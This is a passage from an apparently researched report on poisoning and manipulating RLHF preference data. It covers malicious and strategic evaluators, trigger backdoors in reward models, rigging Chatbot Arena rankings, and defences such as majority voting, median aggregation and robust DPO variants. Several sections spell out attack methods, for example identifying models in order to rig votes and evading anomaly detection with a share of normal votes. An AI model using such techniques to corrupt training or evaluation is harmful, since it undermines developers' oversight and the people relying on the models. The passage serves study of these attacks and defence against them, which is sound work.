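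Attackers who write their own text can make each pair of answers look normal. Baumgärtner and colleagues kept their planted answers close to the originals in wording and meaning, discarded any that were more than one and a half times as long, and concluded that detecting such poison is an ineffective defence. Their conclusion is convincing for filters that check one pair at a time. But each attack planted thousands of pairs about one company or group, so counting names across the dataset would reveal the pattern.

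### Why most flags are false alarms

A test with low error rates can still accuse mostly innocent people if malicious evaluators are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 evaluators are malicious, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest people:

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |

Only 15% of the people the test flags are malicious. Catching all ten attackers would raise that share to just 17%, because almost all the test's errors are false alarms from the large honest group. For half of the flagged people to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

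The same arithmetic applies to labels. In the length experiment, catching 80% of the flipped labels (about 790) also flags about 4,700 clean ones, so 14% of the flags are correct. For sycophancy, only 6% are correct, hardly better than the 4% expected from random flagging.

A stricter threshold gives more reliable flags but catches fewer bad labels. Min and colleagues ranked pairs from Anthropic's original data by influence and had people check the top 100. The checkers judged 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. Such a ranking is useful for deciding which labels people should recheck first, but deleting all 100 pairs would also remove the 38 labels judged right.

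A second test also helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the developer gives the 59 flagged people another test with the same error rates, about eight malicious and two or three honest people fail both, so more than three quarters of those who fail both are malicious. But the errors are often not independent. An agreement check, a Dawid-Skene estimate and a loss filter may all flag an honest person because their tastes are unusual.

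The instructions for OpenAI's contract reviewers that Cox obtained are consistent with this reasoning. Reviewers are supposed to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include speed, repetitive words and AI-style punctuation, which are partly separate signs. Most of them are available only when the evaluator writes something, such as a critique, rather than just clicking.

The instructions also forbid reviewers to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector either, because such tools "are not reliable". If 5% of contractors cheated and a detector had the error rates above, slightly more than half of the people it flagged would be innocent. Human reviewers may make just as many mistakes, though. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and that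 the answer is usually yes. Those answers are other contractors' opinions, so they don't show how often the accusation is right.

Reviewers must also keep their reasons for suspecting AI to themselves, so that evaluators don't learn what to hide. This keeps the clues useful for longer, just as gold questions work only while evaluators can't recognise them. But an honest contractor who writes repetitively or works fast then can't answer the accusation. Reviewers are less likely to discover their false alarms as a result, and nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate without knowing who was innocent. A developer could keep the clues secret and still have a second reviewer examine the same work without knowing the first one's verdict.

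Honest dissenters suffer most from these errors, because many of the methods treat distance from the majority as a sign of bad work. In a further experiment with sycophancy, Min and colleagues reversed the most suspicious 6.26% of labels, although they had flipped only 4.17% in the attack, so at least a third of the reversals changed labels that they had not flipped. Retraining on the resulting labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 56% to 72% on test pairs in which people preferred the less sycophantic answer, but lowered it from 74% to 68% on pairs in which they preferred the more sycophantic one. A model trained on the original, unaltered labels scored 63% and 74%, so the correction went beyond undoing the attack and penalised people who had sincerely preferred the more agreeable answer.

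Huang and colleagues discard pairs that their method classes as ties, which avoids overruling anyone. But the method classed 29% of pairs as ties on MultiPref and 32% on a second dataset, compared with 12% on both under ordinary voting. People disagreed on many of the discarded pairs, so the developer learns less about contested questions.

Removing dissenters can distort the model more than an attack would. Suppose 70 of 100 evaluators always prefer answer *a* and 30 sincerely prefer *b*, and a filter wrongly removes 15 of the 30. The observed preference for *a* rises from 70% to 82%, and the best-fitting score gap rises from 0.85 to 1.54. With β at 0.1, optimal training would make the odds of *a* against *b* about 1,000 times as high as with everyone's labels. The lone saboteur in the earlier example, who spread false labels evenly across the data, changed those odds by less than a fifth.

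## What combining several evaluators can guarantee

A developer who cannot find every bad label can try to outvote the bad ones, by having several people judge each pair and training on the majority's choice. This works well against a few malicious evaluators if the developer assigns pairs at random. Suppose that 5% of evaluators are malicious and three people judge each pair. The chance that at least two of the three are malicious is

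3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

With five people per pair, the chance that at least three are malicious is about 0.1%.

Random assignment also removes most of the advantage of a trigger phrase. Malicious evaluators can still write prompts that contain it, but they would be the majority of evaluators on only 0.7% of those prompts. To get the 212 poisoned pairs that corrupted a reward model in the SUDO experiments, they would need to write about 29,000 prompts, and other people would decide nearly all the labels.

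### One saboteur on a panel

A saboteur doesn't need a majority to do damage, because honest evaluators often disagree. If each honest evaluator picks the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of cases. If one of the three always votes for the worse answer, both of the others have to be right, which happens only 49% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy and for panels of five.

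| Each honest evaluator is right | Three votes, all honest | Three votes, one saboteur | Five votes, all honest | Five votes, one saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 36.0% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 49.0% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 64.0% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 99.1% | 94.8% |

If each honest evaluator is right 70% of the time, a panel of five with one saboteur does worse than a single honest evaluator. A panel with one saboteur needs seven members to do better (74.4%). These figures assume the saboteur always knows which answer is worse. If the saboteur judges only as well as the others and reverses every choice, a panel of three would be right 61.6% of the time.

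When 5% of evaluators are malicious, about 13.5% of three-person panels contain exactly one malicious evaluator. Over all pairs, majority voting raises accuracy to 73.9%, from 66.5% with single labels. But it doesn't reduce the harm that the malicious evaluators do. They lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points with three votes per pair (from 78.4% to 73.9%) and by only 3.5 points with one (from 70% to 66.5%).

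The reason is that everyone now judges three times as many pairs, and a single vote decides a pair whenever the other two people disagree, which is 42% of the time. If honest evaluators are right with probability p, moving from one vote to three reduces the damage from a small number of saboteurs only when

6p(1 − p) < 1,

which means that p must be above about 79%. For checking facts or simple instructions, honest people may well reach that level. In open-ended conversations they may not, as the 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers suggests.

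The calculation also overstates how much combining honest people's judgments helps, because their mistakes aren't independent. In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the majority vote of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and the researchers always right, agreement would have risen to 81%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from workers' shared mistakes, and some from the researchers' errors.

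It is hard to say how many developers use panels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers select evaluators and combine their judgements in very different ways, and that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none.

### When voting fails

One person may hold many accounts. Someone with 20% of the accounts in a project would control at least two of three votes on 10% of pairs, and someone with 30% would control 22% of pairs. The share can be far higher where accounts are easy to create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined an open system for rating AI agents that runs on cryptocurrency networks, and looked for reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a shared source. It flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probable fakes, depending on the network. Once it removed their ratings, many agents had no valid ratings left.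 These ratings don't train models, and companies that hire evaluators usually check more than a cryptocurrency address, but the findings are still a reason not to assume that each account is a different person.

Evaluators may also collude. If three-person panels are drawn at random from 100 evaluators, a group of five friends would have two or more members on only 0.6% of panels. But if people pick their own tasks, two friends can agree to take the same ones and outvote the third person every time. OpenAI's contractors pick tasks from a dashboard, according to the documents Cox obtained, though it isn't clear how many people judge each task.

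An attacker who works alone also gains from choosing which pairs to judge. When three evaluators vote on each pair, the attacker's vote decides the result half the time if honest evaluators are equally likely to pick either response, but only 18% of the time if they are 90% accurate. An attacker who can choose would therefore pick the close pairs, where a bad vote also looks least suspicious.

A private chat has only one rater. The developer could pay reviewers to judge the same conversation, but this raises privacy problems, and the reviewers may not know what the user wanted. *Users as Annotators* points out that earlier work on giving evaluators the right incentives typically assumes a pool of contracted professionals, so it doesn't cover private chats.

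Finally, honest people may be unable to see the flaw, in which case adding evaluators can make the result worse. If each honest evaluator has only a 40% chance of choosing the secure version of the Python code from the experiments on user ratings, perhaps because the insecure one is shorter, a majority of three chooses the secure version 35% of the time and a majority of five 32% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is wrong more than half the time.

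Voting can also produce a confident result when nobody has an opinion. Three people who click at random all agree a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should ask whether the responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed experiments on rigging crowd votes concern Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to this public site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, using the same formula as a reward model but scoring each language model rather than each answer. Researchers ran the experiments on copies of past votes, not on the live ranking. The results show how to change a ranking, but not how to change a trained model.

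An attacker who wants to promote one model first has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified most models correctly more than 95% of the time. Asking "Who are you?" also worked, but the leaderboard discards votes when an answer names the model. The researchers estimated that building a classifier costs about $440.

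The simulated attacker then typed prompts until the target appeared, and voted for or against it. The table shows how many votes this took in a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes.

| Target | Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts typed | Rigged votes as a share of the target's real votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
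| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

The 557 votes that demoted the top model were only 0.03% of all votes. But they were almost 4% of the votes on that model, and this is the share that matters, as it is with poisoned preference pairs.

Most of the typed prompts were wasted because the target rarely appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use nearly all of them. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's score. If a model that the target has often beaten wins more of its other contests, its score rises, and the target's wins against it count for more. For each pair of models that appeared, the simulated attacker worked out which vote would help the target most.

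With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who waited for the target to appear. It still raised them by five or six places when the target appeared in none of the rigged contests. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. Min, Pang and colleagues say hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, although most of the simulations they describe used many more.

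Rankings are easy to change partly because neighbouring models have almost equal scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both of those votes, the leading model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

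This kind of fragility doesn't require an attacker, and it doesn't carry over directly to training. A ranking changes abruptly when one score passes another, even if both have barely moved. But if a reward model scored one answer slightly higher than before, the trained language model would change only slightly.

### Countermeasures against rigged votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge each defence by how much it adds to the attacker's costs, which they write as

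cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier.

A login requirement makes each account more expensive, and a limit on each account's activity increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. With a limit of 50 prompts per account, demoting the top model would take 700 accounts instead of one. If every action required a new prompt, the attacker would have to train a classifier for each one, adding about $2.20 per action, or $77,000 for 35,000 actions. But if an attacker could reuse a prompt until the target appeared and pay only for prompts that led to a vote, 557 prompts would cost about $1,200.

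Both teams also tested ways of spotting rigged votes.

| Countermeasure | Effect in simulation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who repeat the same choice many times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain of an attacker who abstained unless the target appeared | The attacker can vote at random instead |
| Test whether a user's votes fit the normal pattern | Caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent | The attacker can copy the public ranking |
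| Publish a slightly altered ranking | Exposed attackers who copied it | Gives everyone else a less accurate ranking |
| Discard votes against a model that should win more than 70% of the time | Reduced the best methods' gain from about 10 places to six or seven | Discards honest votes too |

The test for normal patterns was easy to evade. Min, Pang and colleagues had one of their simulated attackers cast about 20% of its votes normally, which lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%. Another version of their attack was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

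The last filter in the table has a more basic problem in that it discards honest votes. If honest evaluators prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the filter removes the other 25% of their votes, so the preferred model appears to win every time.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that stopping an attacker with enough money would be almost impossible, since the attacker could hire many people to cast the votes. The researchers worked with the site's developers, who already had bot protection and rate limits and were adding logins. At the time, the developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. *InterPol* (2026) finds that models can still be identified from their answers after a defender has dealt with surface cues such as wording.

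An attacker who wants to change a model's training doesn't need to identify which model wrote an answer, because the behaviour they are targeting, such as longer answers or praise for Coca-Cola, is visible in the answer itself. The countermeasures that depend on accounts, limits and repeated prompts should transfer fairly directly to training data. Tests for unusual voting are less promising there, since honest evaluators disagree more about answers than the public does about which models are generally strong.

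### Means, medians and exaggeration

Some projects ask evaluators for a rating rather than a choice, which makes the rule for combining judgements more important. Suppose five people rate an answer out of 10 and give it 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8. The mean and the median, or middle rating, are both 7. If one of the people who gave an 8 changes it to 0, the mean falls to 5.4 and the median to 6. If ratings had no lower limit, that person could give −1,000 and lower the mean to about −195, but the median would still be 6.

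If one of k evaluators changes their rating, the mean moves by that change divided by k, however large the change is. The median can move only as far as the next rating in order. It lies within the range of the honest ratings as long as fewer than half the evaluators are malicious, but a malicious majority can put it anywhere.

If a vote for *a* counts as 1 and a vote for *b* as 0, a majority vote is the median of the votes. Training on everyone's pooled clicks is closer to taking a mean. An evaluator's record as a whole can be extreme, even though no single click can. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one person's labels converts a 73% preference into a score gap of 1 and a 99.3% preference into a gap of 5. Evaluators can therefore exaggerate by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. For example, someone who slightly prefers short answers, and would honestly pick them 70% of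 the time, can pick them every time.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the result of standard RLHF is a weighted average of what the individual evaluators report. It also proves that, under its assumptions, an evaluator always gains by exaggerating the strength of their preferences, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain.

### Rules under which lying does not pay

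A rule for combining judgements is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their own, whatever the others report. Written out for an evaluator *i*, this means

benefit to *i* from reporting honestly ≥ benefit to *i* from any lie,

where "benefit" is measured by *i*'s true preferences, and the condition must hold for every evaluator and every possible set of reports from the others.

Majority voting on a single pair of answers is strategyproof, meaning that a person who wants *a* to win can do no better than vote for it. The difficulty starts when a developer uses votes on many pairs to score a larger set of answers, because a vote on one pair then affects the others.

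Suppose five evaluators each judge every pair among three answers. Three of them prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, and the other two prefer *b* to *a* to *c*. The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins.

| Answer | Everyone honest | Two evaluators falsely put *c* above *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 8 | 6 |
| *b* | 7 | 7 |
| *c* | 0 | 2 |

The two evaluators get *b* into first place by lying about *a* and *c*, even though all five agreed that *a* was better than *c*. Ranking options by total wins is called the Borda count, and a Bradley-Terry model gives the same ranking if every pair receives the same number of votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) uses this connection to show that public rankings of language models are vulnerable to strategic voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about training and concludes that developers should treat data collection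 as a problem of designing incentives.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how strategic evaluators could affect RLHF. They assume that each evaluator values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. The developer estimates these weights from the evaluators' labels and seeks the model with the highest average value across all evaluators.

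One of their examples has only two people, here called Eva and Finn. Eva cares only about detail and Finn only about politeness. Answer *a* has half a unit of each. Answer *b* has three quarters of a unit of detail and no politeness.

- If both are honest, *a* is worth ½ to Eva and ½ to Finn, a total of 1. Answer *b* is worth ¾ to Eva and nothing to Finn. The developer picks *a*.
- If Eva pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail, *a* appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total falls to ½. The total for *b* is still ¾, and the developer picks *b*.

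Eva's lie raises her benefit from ½ to ¾ and costs Finn everything.

### How much one strategic evaluator can cost

A second example shows how large the damage can be. Suppose ten evaluators care only about helpfulness, with a weight of 1 each. An eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about semicolons. The two answers have the following features.

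| | Helpfulness | Product mentions | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer *b* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

When everyone reports honestly, *a* has a total value of 9.90 and *b* has a total of 0.1. But suppose the eleventh evaluator claims to care only about semicolons and gives them a weight of 10, the largest the developer allows. The reported total for *b* rises to 9.95, just above 9.90, so the developer picks *b*. The other ten evaluators lose a combined benefit of 9.90, while the liar gains 0.1.

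The numbers are illustrative, but the structure comes from the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who conclude that a single strategic evaluator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The strategic evaluator would choose the answer with more semicolons almost every time, while honest evaluators would choose the more helpful answer only 73% of the time.

The example depends on one person being able to claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, the semicolon lie would fail, because *b* would get only about 1. But scaling wouldn't stop Eva, whose weights would become 0.71 and −0.71, giving *b* a total of 0.53 against 0.5 for *a*.

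Kleine Buening and colleagues base their claim that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof on examples for two research methods, both designed for evaluators with conflicting preferences. One maximises the total benefit, and the other maximises the benefit of the person who gains least. Ordinary practice instead fits one reward model to everyone's labels, although evaluators can also gain by exaggerating there.

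### The price of a strategyproof rule

A rule for combining feedback is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k evaluators, any such rule achieves only 1/k of the best possible total benefit in some cases, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. If voters can have any preferences, the only strategyproof rules that can produce three or more outcomes are dictatorships, which always follow the same voter. A rule that only ever chooses between two fixed options can also be strategyproof, but both options may be worthless to everyone.

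A dictatorship can produce far less total benefit than another choice would. Suppose there are 100 evaluators, and the dictator values answer *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.99, while the other 99 value *b* at 1 and *a* at practically nothing. The dictator's choice is *a*, which gives a total benefit of about 1, when *b* would have given almost 100. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help when everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, because the result is always somebody's favourite and never the shared second choice.

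These are worst cases. The theorem shows that a developer can't have a general guarantee of both honesty and good results without assuming something about people's preferences or the answers the model can give. It does not show that a strategyproof rule loses 99% of the benefit in a normal project, where most evaluators want roughly the same thing.

### A median of evaluators

The solution that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose relies on such an assumption. Their algorithm has four steps:

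1. Fit a separate set of weights to each evaluator's labels.
2. Work out how uncertain each set is, given how many labels the evaluator supplied.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across all evaluators.
4. Choose the language model with the best guaranteed result, assuming the least favourable medians that the uncertainty allows.

In the semicolon example, the reported weights on semicolons are ten zeros and one 10, so the median is 0. The median weight on helpfulness is 1. With these medians, the developer picks *a*, so the lie doesn't change the choice.

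Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm knows everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty is always an evaluator's best choice. The proof assumes that the algorithm can raise or lower each feature of the model independently. It sets a feature as high as possible if the median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so only the median's sign matters. An evaluator who agrees with that sign already has what they want. One who disagrees gains nothing by exaggerating, because a more extreme weight on the same side doesn't move the median, and pretending to agree could only move it further from their view.

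Real features don't vary independently. More detail usually makes an answer longer, and adding warnings makes it less direct. When features are linked like this, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the only possible answers are again *a*, with half a unit each of detail and politeness, and *b*, with three quarters of a unit of detail and no politeness.

| Evaluator | Weight on detail | Weight on politeness |
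|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | 0.4 |
| Finn | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grace | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Eva slightly prefers *b* to *a*, valuing them at 0.75 and 0.7 respectively. With the honest medians, *a* scores 0.45 and *b* scores 0.375, so *a* wins. If Eva claims not to care about politeness, its median weight falls to 0. Then *a* scores 0.25, and *b* wins.

Even with independent features, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. The most an evaluator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

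κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from that evaluator, and κ is lower the better those labels cover everything the model might do. Four times as many labels per person halve the bound.

This requirement is hard to meet for a language model. The smallest model in the label-flipping experiments by Kusaka and colleagues had 3,072 features. With 1,000 labels per evaluator, √(d/n) is 1.75. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 307,000 labels from each evaluator, almost twice the size of Anthropic's entire 2022 dataset. The bound is an upper limit on what a liar could gain, so the algorithm may do better than it suggests, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments showing by how much. A developer could also use far fewer features, such as length, politeness and accuracy, but might then leave out whatever the attacker cares about.

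The algorithm's guarantee also depends on how evaluators' weights are distributed. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the result approaches the best average benefit as more evaluators join and each supplies more labels, but only if the median weight approaches the mean. This happens if the weights are spread evenly around the average. Suppose instead that 70 out of 100 evaluators give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 30 give it −4. The median is 1 and the mean is −0.5, and adding more people in the same proportions changes neither. The algorithm would push the feature up, although this makes people worse off on average. The median limits a liar's influence because it doesn't depend on how extreme a weight is, so it also doesn't reflect severe harm to a minority.

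Strategyproofness removes the reason to lie about what one wants, but it does not defend against malice in general. A person who really wants the model to write insecure code can report that preference honestly. The median protects the model from this person by giving each evaluator only limited influence. That protection depends on counting each person only once, because someone with 51 of 101 accounts controls every median.

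### Paying for honest answers

A developer can also use payments to encourage truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several payment schemes that reward truthful answers when nobody can check them. The simplest pays people when their answer matches someone else's. If honest evaluators pick the better answer 70% of the time, two of them match 58% of the time. A saboteur who always picks the worse answer matches an honest evaluator only 30% of the time and would earn about half as much. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a rule designed to give truthful evaluators more influence or pay in the long run than those who misreport.

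Such payments should work best on careless evaluators, who are there for the money. An attacker who values the sabotage more than the wage will accept the loss. Paying for matches also penalises honest people with unusual views, and it rewards evaluators who all copy the same chatbot. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think they are often impractical.

### Whether evaluators know enough to lie well

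Strategic lies may not matter much in practice, because real evaluators rarely know enough to lie effectively. Eva has to know which answers are possible, what Finn and Grace will report, and how the developer will combine the reports. A paid evaluator usually knows none of this.

A lie based on a wrong guess can backfire. Suppose the two evaluators who prefer *b* to *a* to *c* falsely put *c* above *a*, not knowing that two of the other three prefer *c* to *a* to *b* and the third prefers *a* to *c* to *b*. If everyone is honest, *a* wins six comparisons, *c* five and *b* four, so the pair get their second choice. If the pair lie, *c* wins seven and *a* and *b* win four each, so they get the answer they like least.

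The Chatbot Arena experiments give some idea of how much knowledge helps an attacker. In a simulation with 25 models, attackers who knew every past vote raised their target model by an average of five places, while those who knew only the published scores raised it by three. Both groups knew more than an evaluator on a training project does. Chatbot Arena publishes its scores and, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), releases part of its data so that anyone can audit the ranking, while developers normally don't show evaluators a reward model's scores.

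Ignorance therefore makes it harder to tell lies that depend on other people's votes, but it does much less to prevent exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact* finds that exaggerating helps an evaluator whatever the others report. An evaluator who slightly prefers short answers can choose them every time without knowing anything about colleagues or training methods. If one evaluator in 100 does this, the result barely changes, but 30 acting independently would raise a 70% preference to 79%, as the 30 who shared a chatbot did in the earlier example.

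## Training methods and procedures that limit the damage

Some false labels will get past every test and vote. Developers can still reduce the harm by changing how training uses labels, how evaluators share the work, or what happens to the model after training.

### Correcting for random flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) covers the case where a developer knows what share ε of the labels has flipped at random, but not which ones. It changes the DPO loss so that the effect of the flips cancels out on average.

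Write L(*a*) for the ordinary loss when the label favours *a*, and L(*b*) when it favours *b*. The developer wants a new loss, N, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss for the true label. If the true label is *a*, the data show *a* with probability 1 − ε and *b* with probability ε. If the true label is *b*, it is the other way round. This gives two equations:

(1 − ε) N(*a*) + ε N(*b*) = L(*a*)

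(1 − ε) N(*b*) + ε N(*a*) = L(*b*)

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − ε and the bottom one by ε, then subtracting, removes N(*b*) and leaves

N(*a*) = [(1 − ε) L(*a*) − ε L(*b*)] / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, the half-trained model gave *a* a 73% chance of winning, so L(*a*) was 0.31 and L(*b*) was 1.31. With ε at 10%, the new losses are 0.19 for *a* and 1.44 for *b*. If *a* is the true label, the new losses average 0.31 over the flips, which equals the original L(*a*).

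The correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 here, to the pull of every label, including false ones. The honest label's pull rises from 0.27 to 0.39, and the false label's from 0.73 to 0.86. The method works because there are nine honest labels for every false one, so the average pull towards *a* is 0.27, the same as with clean data. Under ordinary DPO it would be 0.17.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that if a share ε of the labels flip, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as it would with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels flip, and 25 times as many if 40% do.

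They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The reviews averaged 0.99 for positive sentiment, as high as with clean labels, while those from ordinary DPO averaged 0.88. The same correction works for a reward model, where it raised the average score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94.

### Why coordinated flips defeat the correction

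The derivation assumes that every pair is equally likely to have flipped. If a share q of the labels on some subject favours *a*, minimising the corrected loss leads the model to predict a preference for *a* of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This is the earlier formula for random flips, solved for the original preference. It moves every prediction further from 50%, whichever side is ahead. This corrects the prediction if random flips have shrunk an honest majority's lead, but makes the error worse if an attacker has created the majority.

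The saboteur who supplied 60% of the labels on introducing pets reduced the preference for the better answer to 46%. With ε at 10%, the correction lowers it further, to 45%. On prompts with a trigger, where the safer answer won only 20% of the time, the correction lowers the prediction to 12.5%. If the attacker picks the harmful answer every time, the formula gives −12.5%. No model can predict a negative probability, so the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, and training strengthens the backdoor for as long as it runs.

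A better estimate of ε wouldn't solve this, because the right value for the triggered prompts would be close to 100% and the method only works below 50%. The developer would also have to know which prompts needed a different value, and a developer who knew that would already have found the attack.

Even the overall flip rate is hard to estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their theory and choose it in practice by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out labels. Those labels may also include some from an attacker. *TPO* (2026) tests robust versions of DPO against both random and selected flips using clean validation data, but a developer under attack can't be sure their validation data is clean.

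An older variant, conservative DPO, adds a share of the opposite loss instead of subtracting it. With ε at 10%, no prediction can go above 90% or below 10%, which limits a backdoor. But this weakens honest preferences in the same way, and in the film-review test conservative DPO scored 0.83, worse than ordinary DPO.

### Giving surprising labels less weight

Distributionally robust DPO, or Dr. DPO, needs no estimate of the flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average loss with

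−β′ × log( average of e^(−L/β′) ),

where L is the ordinary loss on each pair and β′ is a setting. Distributionally robust methods consider every dataset within a certain distance of the real one. Usually they train for the one on which the model does worst. This formula instead favours the one on which the model does best, so labels that the model finds improbable lose influence.

Each pair's weight is proportional to e^(−L/β′). At the default β′ = 1, this is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. In the example, the honest label gets a weight of 0.73 and the false one 0.27. Their ordinary pulls were 0.27 and 0.73, so after weighting both have a pull of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20, and the false label no longer has an advantage.

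The table shows how often models trained on Anthropic's data gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. Wu, Xie and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and flipped labels at random.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Noise-corrected DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

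Dr. DPO did best at every level of label flipping, though it still lost more than seven points when 40% of the labels were flipped. On a second measure, GPT-4 preferred the Dr. DPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 56.7% of the time with no added flips, but 61.7% of the time with 40% flipped. False labels are unlikely to have improved the answers, so these win rates are probably rough.

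Because the pulls are equal, the net pull is also always towards the answer that most labels favour. If 70% of the labels on a subject favour *a*, the net pull at β′ = 1 is towards *a*, however wide the gap has become. The table compares the predictions that would minimise each loss with ε at 10%, assuming the model can learn each subject separately.

| Labels favouring the better answer | DPO | Conservative | Noise-corrected | Dr. DPO |
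|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no attack) | 70% | 66% | 75% | towards 100% |
| 46% (saboteur on one subject) | 46% | 47% | 45% | towards 0% |
| 20% (attacker's trigger) | 20% | 26% | 12.5% | towards 0% |

Dr. DPO therefore works like a majority vote on each subject. It completely overrides a minority with 30% of the labels, whether that minority is malicious or honest, but an attacker with a private trigger succeeds completely. A higher β′ weakens all of these effects.

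In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat false labels as rare outliers. Their method can add a correction to the score gap of any pair, with a penalty of λ per unit of correction. If a label's pull would exceed λ, training favours correcting that pair over changing the reward model to fit it, so no label can pull harder than λ. With λ at 0.5, the false label in the example would have a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.73, and the honest one would be unaffected.

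These methods reduce the weight of labels to which the model assigns low probability, so they stop working once the model has learned the attacker's pattern. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Flipping a label changes its weight in the gradient from 1 − σ(gap) in one direction to σ(gap) in the other. These two weights always sum to 1, so the flip changes the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. A developer can therefore calculate in advance which flips would do the most harm. One version removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, and another gives them less weight.

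In the toy reward model for length and safety, removing the 40 pairs with a five-unit difference in length would block the attacker's best flips. The attacker would then need about 36 one-unit flips, up from 25 flips before, to create the same preference for long answers. The improvement is small because the removed pairs also contained many honest votes for short answers. Removing high-impact pairs should help even less against a trigger, since attackers who use one can succeed with randomly chosen pairs.

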